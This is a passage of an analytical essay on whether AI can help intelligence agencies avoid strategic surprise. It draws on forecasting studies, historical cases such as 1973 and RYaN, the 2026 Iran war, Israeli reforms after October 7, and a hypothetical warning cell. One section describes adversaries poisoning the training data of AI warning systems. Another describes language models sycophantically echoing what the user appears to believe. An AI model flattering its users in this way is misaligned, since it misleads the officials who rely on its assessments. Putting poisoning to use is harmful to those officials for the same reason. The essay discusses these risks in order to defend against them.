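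Balakrishnan and colleagues think the main obstacle is data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but wars are rare and resemble one another less than storms do. Many conflict datasets hold only dozens or hundreds of examples, while the researchers want tens of thousands. They also accept that no dataset will capture one person's impulsive decision, and that current systems tend to "fight the last war".

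The study's examples of success are weaker than its diagnosis. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system, Raven Sentry, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The study does not report how many false alarms either produced. Raven Sentry also operated in a war that had lasted for years, where past attacks are a good guide to the next one.

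The study suggests checking whether a model would have foreseen Pearl Harbor or September 11 from what analysts knew at the time. This would not be a fair test of an ordinary language model, because its training data includes many accounts of both attacks. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably work. Developers would have to test on new crises or train a model only on text written before the attacks.

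AI can help without being better than the analysts. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, set out the mathematics. Suppose an agency has a forecast g and a model offers a different one, f. The agency can move some fraction λ of the way towards the model:

new forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Let e be the error of the agency's forecast (g minus the outcome), d the model's disagreement with it (f − g), and E the average over many questions. The combined forecast g + λd has an average squared error of E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]. This is lowest when λ = −E[de]/E[d²], which reduces the error by E[de]²/E[d²]. The improvement depends on whether the model tends to disagree in a direction that corrects the agency's errors, which even a model that is worse overall can do.

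One study tested older open models, which couldn't search the web, on 4,974 forecasting questions. The best model's error was about 25% higher than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistics, but combining the two cut the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%. The gain roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, so an agency that wants a useful second opinion should get the software's forecast before showing it the agency's view. The models also contributed more where fewer people were forecasting, which fits the idea that AI helps most with neglected countries.

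### Brenner's objections

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not end strategic surprise, though he accepts that it will improve short-term political forecasting and wants governments to adopt it quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, published in International Security, Brenner (2026) says the necessary data is often missing or false, and leaders will still misread or politicise what they are told. In his shorter essay, he adds that AI learns from the past and can't open closed minds, and that governments react to each other's moves.

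Missing data hampers people just as much. In 1962, neither a person nor a machine could have found missiles in photographs of western Cuba that no aircraft had taken. Better software helps with unread or untranslated reports, but it can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) raise a possible exception in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They write that, in an extreme case, AI might infer roughly what leaders said behind closed doors from other evidence. Sadat's choice of October 6 would be a hard test, since he told nobody for a week.

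The objection that AI learns from the past is weaker than it looks. Brenner's example, the CIA's conclusion that missiles in Cuba would break with Soviet practice, was a human mistake. The objection does apply to systems like ViEWS, whose main input is past violence, but language models seem less bound by precedent. Iran had responded with restraint to strikes in June 2025, yet several of the models Li and colleagues tested predicted on February 28 that this war would be different and would probably spread.

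Better forecasts won't open the minds of leaders who have already decided what to believe. In 1973 Eli Zeira, Israel's military intelligence chief, overruled his own officers, and he could have overruled a computer too. Israel's cabinet had only one official estimate of the chance of war, so AI might still help by giving leaders a second estimate that their intelligence chief hadn't filtered. It is unknown whether a prime minister would trust that estimate over a confident general.

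Brenner's strongest point is that governments, unlike the weather, adjust to what other governments do. Human analysts face this difficulty too, and better models may make it worse because attackers can also use them. India had to learn from an ambassador's photographs what American analysts looked for, but a modern planner could ask a commercial model which signs would give an attack away and then remove them. Pruet and colleagues add that AI may let one side plan more moves ahead and set traps that the other can't see. It may also allow military research to move into data centres, where satellites have little to photograph.

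Brenner also argues that even a machine with human-like intelligence would have a point of view and could therefore be surprised. The same is true of people, so the argument doesn't show whether machines or people would be surprised more often.

### Planted data

An opponent can deceive an AI warning system by feeding it false information or by planting false examples in its training data. The Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes the second method, called data poisoning. False radio traffic, such as Germany produced near Cologne in 1944, has to persuade an analyst at the right moment, whereas poisoned training data could mislead every user of a system, possibly years after it was planted.

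An attacker might be able to mislead a warning model without breaking into any system. If a neighbour moves its army to the border every spring for an exercise, a model that learns from outcomes will learn that troops on the border in spring are harmless. Egypt's repeated exercises had much the same effect on Israeli analysts before the 1973 war.

Social media and news sites are easier to contaminate than satellite pictures, so the risk of poisoned data is greatest in the open sources that commercial forecasting tools rely on. Balakrishnan and colleagues call detecting poisoned data a critical technical challenge. It is unknown how often an opponent could succeed against a real warning system.

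### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. An officer who asks for evidence that a build-up is an exercise will probably get a fluent paragraph saying that it is. The divided answers on the eve of the Iran war may be a mild example. Two models reported signs of war when asked about war and signs of diplomacy when asked about diplomacy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weight the models gave to the Geneva talks, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

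Balakrishnan and colleagues say that generative AI is less prone to human cognitive biases, but its answers can still reflect the bias of whoever writes the question. Human subordinates also tell their chiefs what they want to hear, and Israel's Military Intelligence reprimanded an officer who didn't. A model can argue the opposite case without risk of reprimand, but someone has to think to ask for it.

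### One model, many agencies

In 1973 American intelligence accepted Israel's view that Egypt was holding an exercise and passed it back to Israel, which took it as confirmation. NIPP (2025), an American defence think tank, calls this a closed cycle of mutual affirmation. If several agencies relied on the same AI model, they could create the same cycle without communicating.

If intelligence agencies relied on the same AI model, their mistakes would tend to coincide, just as sensors that all depend on the enemy using electronics would fail together if the enemy stopped using them. The loss of independence might be modest, since agencies already share reports and often assumptions, and they would give the model different secrets. But a government that counted three matching assessments as three independent opinions would be too confident. Brenner similarly warns that if competing AI systems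 reached a consensus, surprise would become more likely.

### Warning that outruns understanding

AI can detect within seconds that a fleet has left port, but leaders may need days to work out why. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, uses the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 as its example. Governments could see the ships and aircraft, but the exercises could have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

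Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation, so an early alarm may lead them to raise readiness or move forces while they are still unsure. The opponent sees this and responds, and the leaders then have to interpret a crisis they partly created. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it can be reversed, and whether it creates commitments or narrows later choices.

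This advice suits a nuclear crisis better than the Gaza border. On the night before October 7, Israel's generals took only quiet, reversible steps of the kind RSIS favours, but a visible troop movement would probably have done more good.

The best historical example of a computer-aided system that increased fear is the Soviet programme RYaN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike, and the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began the programme. Officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual blood drives.

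In a 1990 review, declassified in 2015, the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a KGB computer model that weighed about 40,000 pieces of data to compare Soviet strength with American strength. The model set American strength at 100, and Soviet officials thought a Soviet score of 60 was safe and 70 desirable. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

A low score might mean that the Soviet Union was weak, but it couldn't show that the United States meant to attack. The reports from abroad were little better as evidence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues doubted that the United States planned to attack but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the details as confirmation of a planned attack.

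In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The 1990 review considered the danger serious. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

Andropov and others already feared an attack, and their fear shaped the choice of what to count, so the computer probably didn't create it. But the computer expressed that fear as a number that kept getting worse. The list of signs also gave officers little reason to report evidence of peace. An AI system could weigh evidence for and against an attack, but only if its designers asked for both.

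### Who was surprised in the 2026 war on Iran?

After the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran attacked energy sites in the Gulf states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas is shipped. Qatar halted gas production on March 2. The United States and Israel were poorly prepared for Iran's response, and writers disagree about whether AI was to blame.

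In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander who founded an AI company, describes a loop in which planners build their assumptions into a system and train it on data that reflects them. The system then ranks unusual scenarios low and leaves them out of the main briefing. Busy commanders accept whatever matches their doctrine, which strengthens it. In his account, the data from 2015 to 2024 suggested that Iran would fight through proxies and avoid strangling the Gulf's economy, so the software gave a closure of the Strait of Hormuz a low probability and put it in an annex.

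The loop is plausible, but Srivatsan offers no output from an American or Israeli planning system to show that it happened. He cites a Cato Institute blog post on the war's strategy for the claim that the software labelled the alternatives "Low Confidence".

Brenner mentions in passing a simpler explanation, that President Trump was certain the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the strait. This explanation doesn't require the software to have failed, and Trump's certainty resembles Zeira's in 1973. The two explanations could both be true, since a system whose output supported his view would have made him more confident.

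The tests by Li and colleagues count somewhat against Srivatsan. By March 1, commercial models given only news reports had generated arguments that a government fighting for survival would disrupt the strait even if that hurt its own exports. So AI doesn't inevitably dismiss the idea. But the researchers asked about the strait directly, and only after the strikes began. Before the strikes, all of the models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, which is close to the "Contained Escalation" that Srivatsan says the military's systems favoured.

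Srivatsan also cites the American strike on a primary school in Minab, which caused heavy civilian casualties. He attributes it to satellite images taken when the site still belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. He gives no targeting system output for this strike, so his account doesn't show whether software or people failed to notice that the images were old. The strike was a targeting error, so it is weak evidence about warning of attacks.

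Even if a planning system did rate the closure of the strait as unlikely, it may not have been wrong. For decades, Iran had threatened to close the strait without doing so. But even a 5% chance of losing much of the world's gas supply justifies a plan, and deciding which unlikely disasters to plan for was the commanders' job. The software would deserve more of the blame if they never saw its estimate.

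## What reduces the risk of being surprised?

### Israel's devil's advocate

After the 1973 war, Israel's Military Intelligence set up a unit to argue against the directorate's own assessments. Its formal name is the Control Department, but Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Hanauer and Connell report that by the time of the October 7 attack, the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

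The unit still warned about Hamas. Its head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the strategic situation changing. He made this argument four times between September 21 and 27, once in a speech to intelligence officers, and Hamas attacked ten days later.

His warning was broad and gave no date, which made it easier to set aside. A Channel 12 headline quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion by thousands. Hanauer and Connell think the unit was too small to test Israel's assessments of all its enemies, but they doubt that a larger unit would have changed the minds of senior officers.

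A devil's advocate's objections can also be weak evidence of an attack, because objecting is its job. Suppose a devil's advocate unit objects to the official view of Gaza in 80% of the weeks before an attack and in 60% of ordinary weeks. By Bayes' rule, an objection should raise a 2% chance of attack only to about 2.6%. If an analyst objects in 40% of the weeks before an attack but in only 5% of ordinary weeks, that analyst's objection should raise the chance from 2% to 14%. Officers who discount a routine dissenter may therefore be reasoning correctly, although nobody has shown that Israeli officers reasoned this way in 2023.

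Four warnings in a week may have been unusual for the unit. If so, officers who knew how often it normally objected had good reason to pay attention. A unit like this could record how often it objects and publish the figure with each objection. It could also say whether it believes its own argument or is only testing the official one. Israel National News reports that the army has since re-established the unit in a larger form. More staff could produce better objections, but if they mainly produce more of them, officers will have less reason to heed each one.

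Hanauer and Connell recommend a formal dissent channel, like the one American diplomats have, so that junior analysts could get their views to senior officials without fear of retaliation. In Israel, even a general's warning was delayed. Amit Saar, who headed Military Intelligence's research division, says he drafted an emergency letter warning the prime minister and the security cabinet that Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah thought Israel's political divisions and low military readiness made this a good time to attack. He had permission to send it after the Simchat Torah holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday itself. Hanauer and Connell find it significant that a general needed permission at all. They concede that a dissent channel wouldn't make senior officials more receptive.

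They also want all analysts to learn structured techniques, such as imagining a disaster and working out what would have led to it. The evidence for these is modest. A RAND study they cite found that American reports using such techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports did, but that doesn't mean they were right more often. Still, before October 7 it would clearly have been worth testing Hamas's invasion plan in a war game, with one side attacking the border defences as they actually stood on a holiday morning. Israel had the plan, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability.

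### What Israel has changed since 2023

For the third anniversary of the October 7 attack, the Israeli army published a long list of reforms, including making warning of war the main responsibility of Military Intelligence. *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes a new warning centre, known by the Hebrew acronym TMUNA, that is meant to combine intelligence from all fronts into one picture. The centre addresses a real failure, because many officers had seen only some of the signs on the night before the attack.

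The United States went the other way in 2011, when the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, abolished the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The official argument was that all analysts are responsible for strategic warning in their own areas. Hanauer and Connell reply that analysts get little or no training in warning. The cases don't show who is right. The United States predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine without a warning officer, while Israel was surprised in 2023 although it had a directorate responsible for warning. But Ukraine was a top priority with a huge army on its border. The lack of a warning officer would do more harm if a crisis developed in a country that few analysts were watching.

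The most important change is that analysts are to concentrate on changes in the enemy's readiness and abilities, and give less weight to its presumed intentions and "reassuring signs". This would have helped in 1973, when Military Intelligence explained away two armies because it was sure that Egypt didn't want war. Commanders on the Golan Heights came close to this approach when they reinforced against the Syrian tanks they could see, although analysts expected no war.

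Planning for what an enemy can do, regardless of what it seems to intend, would have helped less in 2023, because Israel also misjudged what Hamas could do. The rule is also hard to sustain, because an enemy that can attack can usually do so for years, and an army that ignores intentions must either stay on alert or find some other reason to stand down. Ignoring every reassuring sign would also discard useful information. It seems better to ask how easily the enemy could fake each sign. Sending most of an army home, for example, is much harder to fake than a phone call on a tapped line.

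Other reforms deal with knowledge of the enemy. Military Intelligence has set up courses on Islam and intelligence research with outside experts, and a department for basic intelligence, meaning background knowledge about the enemy. The courses also teach the limits of intelligence. The army's announcement doesn't include the number of fluent Arabic speakers the directorate has added, which would be a better measure of change.

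Yariv Inbar, a Military Intelligence veteran, doubts that courses are the answer. In Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7*, he argues that a "sterile, laboratory-like mastery" of the enemy's culture is dangerous because it makes analysts think they have a shortcut to understanding how the enemy thinks. He would recruit people who already know that culture, including more Druze officers and people who have run agents for the Shin Bet or Unit 504. He also wants the directorate to reward analysts who keep objecting when it is difficult. His best example is V, the Unit 8200 sergeant who warned of the invasion. But he describes people like her as having studied Arab and Islamic culture deeply, so her case is weak evidence against study.

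Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given combat brigades their own specialists in human, visual, signals and open-source intelligence. Forward intelligence centres work alongside the troops. The army admits that this could overwhelm commanders with information, so it wants staff to process reports before passing them on.

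These specialists mostly help forces that are already fighting. A brigade's human-intelligence officer can question prisoners, but is unlikely to have an agent who knows what Hamas's leaders are planning. The number of agents the Shin Bet now has in Gaza is secret. The army's list of changes in Military Intelligence includes no successor to Hatzav, the open-source unit that read Arabic social media until the army closed it in 2021.

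Some reforms are still plans. Military Intelligence was still setting up a division for data and AI in October 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* lists changes to the directorate's working methods among the planned measures. The army also says that it has made self-doubt a daily part of intelligence work and gives minority views more room. Outsiders can't easily check that, and Ben Kimon writes that the directorate will be judged by the next warning it has to give. Inbar points out that Israel drew similar conclusions after 1973 and created overlapping research staffs, but was surprised again.

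### Working with a machine that might be wrong

Agencies that use AI for warning can adopt several practices to guard against errors seen in experiments and past surprises. The evidence for these practices varies widely.

One safeguard is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which reduces overreliance, and to keep that judgement from the machine until it has answered. Everyone in the experiment with West Point cadets answered first, so it can't show how much the order helped. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the machine is right.

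Analysts also need an easy way to check the machine's work. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. A warning system that prints a fluent paragraph under each forecast may therefore do harm. It would be better to link each claim to its source recording or photograph and require someone to open a sample of these sources every day.

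Training alone is a weak defence against missed events, which are the errors that matter most for warning. It didn't reduce them among Skitka's students, and the West Point test didn't measure them.

A display of what the agency isn't collecting deals with missed events more directly. For each source, it would show when the source last worked, which hours and places it covers, and when it was last tested. An officer could then tell whether a lack of reports meant that the agency had looked and seen nothing or that it hadn't looked. In 1973, such a display would have shown Israel's chief of staff that the listening devices were off. In 2023, it would have shown that Unit 8200 didn't collect in Gaza overnight or at weekends. The argument for it comes from these cases, not from experiments. People outside the unit that runs the source would also have to see the display, because Eli Zeira knew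 that the devices were off in 1973.

Staff can test their sensors and watchers by planting signs, such as staged footage in a camera feed, and counting how many they catch. Experiments on visual search support this, but people improve mainly at finding targets like the ones they have practised on, so the planted signs have to vary. Even if the watchers catch all 20 signs planted in a year, they might still be missing as many as 14% of such signs, because 20 tests are too few to rule that out at the usual 95% confidence level.

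A red team, a group that plays the enemy, should do some of the testing with simple tools. It could plan a raid using only couriers and paper, walk up to the fence dressed as farmers, or cut the power to a camera tower. Hamas did much the same to the Gaza barrier. Red team members still think like the defender's soldiers, which limits what they can find. They should also know what the enemy is likely to know about the sensors, because India's engineers learned from American satellite pictures what to hide.

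Agencies should score alarms and forecasts over time, as forecasting tournaments do. Attacks are so rare that judging a warning system on them alone would take decades, but analysts can also predict things that happen every month, such as whether a particular unit will train again or whether troops will leave after an exercise. Agencies should also record what the defender did after each alarm. If the army moved troops and no attack followed, they should mark the alarm "unresolved", because the troop movement may have prevented the attack. The Israeli army should have recorded its Passover 2023 alarm this way instead of as a "false alarm".

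Some sources should use different channels from the rest, so that one countermeasure can't cut them all off. An informer who reports in person, a sentry with binoculars and a reader of local newspapers can all keep working when the enemy stops using phones. Different people should also assess the sources independently before comparing notes. In 2023, Israel's sentries and its signals intelligence staff reported the same drills separately, but the senior officers who dismissed both sets of reports held the same belief about Hamas. Israel National News reports that the army has strengthened the intelligence centres in its collection units so that they can challenge one another, which is a step toward independent assessment.

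### Defence that holds without warning

These practices all depend on somebody believing the warning in time. The alternative is to keep enough troops in place to survive an attack that nobody predicted. The Israeli army's inquiries found that it had planned its defence on the assumption that there would be a warning, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, has made a surprise war the scenario the army plans for.

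The army reports that it has more than doubled its forces on standby and in reserve across all sectors. The air force keeps up to four times as many forces on alert as before the war. Near Gaza, the army has built about 40 posts along the routes it expects Hamas to use, and border communities now have eight defence drills a year instead of two, and the drills are more complex. Field commanders have more authority to open fire without asking, and the air force and regional commands have prepared fire plans for every border. Staff are to review the threat scenarios every six months. The army also holds surprise drills.

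Extra troops have a big advantage over better intelligence, because they help however the warning failed, whether the sensors were off, the enemy used couriers or a general dismissed the report. But they have to be ready for the right kind of attack. The company at the Paga outpost was at its posts on October 7 but had too few weapons and the wrong training.

The military correspondent Yehoshua warns in *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7* (2026) that an army can rehearse surprise dozens of times and still miss the one scenario it didn't think of. Israel was poorly prepared for Hamas's tunnels in the 2014 war and, according to Amos Malka, a former head of Military Intelligence, then concentrated too much on tunnels. On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked above ground. Placing posts along the expected routes could repeat the mistake.

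The main drawback of stationing more troops on a border is that it requires many people. Keeping one extra battalion of 500 soldiers there all year takes 182,500 days of service. If reservists each serve 60 days a year, the army needs about 3,000 of them, and they spend those two months away from their jobs and families. Israel has to do this on several borders at once. It also held about 64% of the Gaza Strip in October 2026, and Yehoshua asks how long it can hold that territory, at what cost and with how many troops.

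Israel's reservists are already tired. Ben Kimon's article, *מתיחת הפנים של צה"ל מאז 7/10* ("The IDF's facelift since October 7"), calls them the one problem the reforms don't solve. It says the army has pushed them to the limit, and senior officers warn that they will reach breaking point. Ben-Gurion chose a small regular army with large reserves because Israel couldn't afford more soldiers, and that is still true. An army that can't keep doubled forces on alert for years will eventually send some home, and it will need good warning to know when that is safe.

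### One day in a warning cell

In a hypothetical army that has adopted all these practices, a cell of five analysts watches one stretch of border. The cell usually estimates a 2% chance of an attack in any given week.

At six in the morning, the duty analyst checks the coverage display. The cameras are working, but the display marks the phone intercepts and the drone as "not collecting". A server failure stopped the intercepts at 1 a.m., and fog has grounded the drone. Overnight, an agent reported in person that a local enemy commander had sent his family away.

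At seven, before opening the AI's assessment, each analyst writes down the chance of an attack within a week. Their estimates range from 2% to 7%. The AI's assessment puts the chance at 0.5% and classifies the activity across the border as an exercise, partly because the phones are quiet. The analysts strike out that reason, since the phones seem quiet only because the server is down.

The machine's other evidence is a call from the previous evening in which an officer seems to be discussing a drill. The cell's rules require someone who speaks the dialect to listen to any recording that supports a reassuring conclusion. The woman who listens to this one finds that the software got a muffled phrase wrong, and that the officer said the bulldozers must arrive with full tanks.

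An officer tests a cell's analysts by planting staged warning signs in the material they monitor. The analysts must report any sign as real before they can ask whether it is a test. When a camera shows three bulldozers parked near the fence, they report them, and the officer says the bulldozers aren't his. His sign that day was a staged clip of a man pacing out the distance between two cameras, and everyone missed it. The cell has now caught 17 of the last 20 planted signs.

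At noon, the analysts make a joint estimate. They judge that the commander would be three times as likely to send his family away before an attack as in an ordinary week, and that the unit would be twice as likely to move bulldozers. They count the phone call and the pictures as one piece of evidence because both concern the same bulldozers. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by three and two gives 6 to 49, or about 11%. The analysts take turns arguing the opposite case, and today's objector argues that the unit is on an exercise, since it also moved bulldozers in March. The others keep the estimate because they had already allowed for that when they rated the bulldozer movement only twice as likely.

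At an 11% chance of attack, an alert is worthwhile if the attack would do more than about nine times as much damage as the alert costs. The cell recommends waking the standby company, warning the village security squads and moving a battalion closer. The commander agrees to the first two but refuses to move the battalion because the enemy would see it, and he writes down his reason.

The week passes without an attack. The army logs the alarm as unresolved, because the enemy may have noticed the extra patrols. If the army scored forecasts only by squared error, the cell's 11% would score 0.0121 and the machine's 0.5% would score 0.000025, making the machine look almost 500 times better. The machine would look better after every peaceful week, even if it never predicted an attack. So the army also scores both on smaller questions, such as whether the bulldozers would leave by Sunday.

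If the attack had come that week, the standby company and the troops already in the border posts would have had to hold for hours until the battalion arrived.
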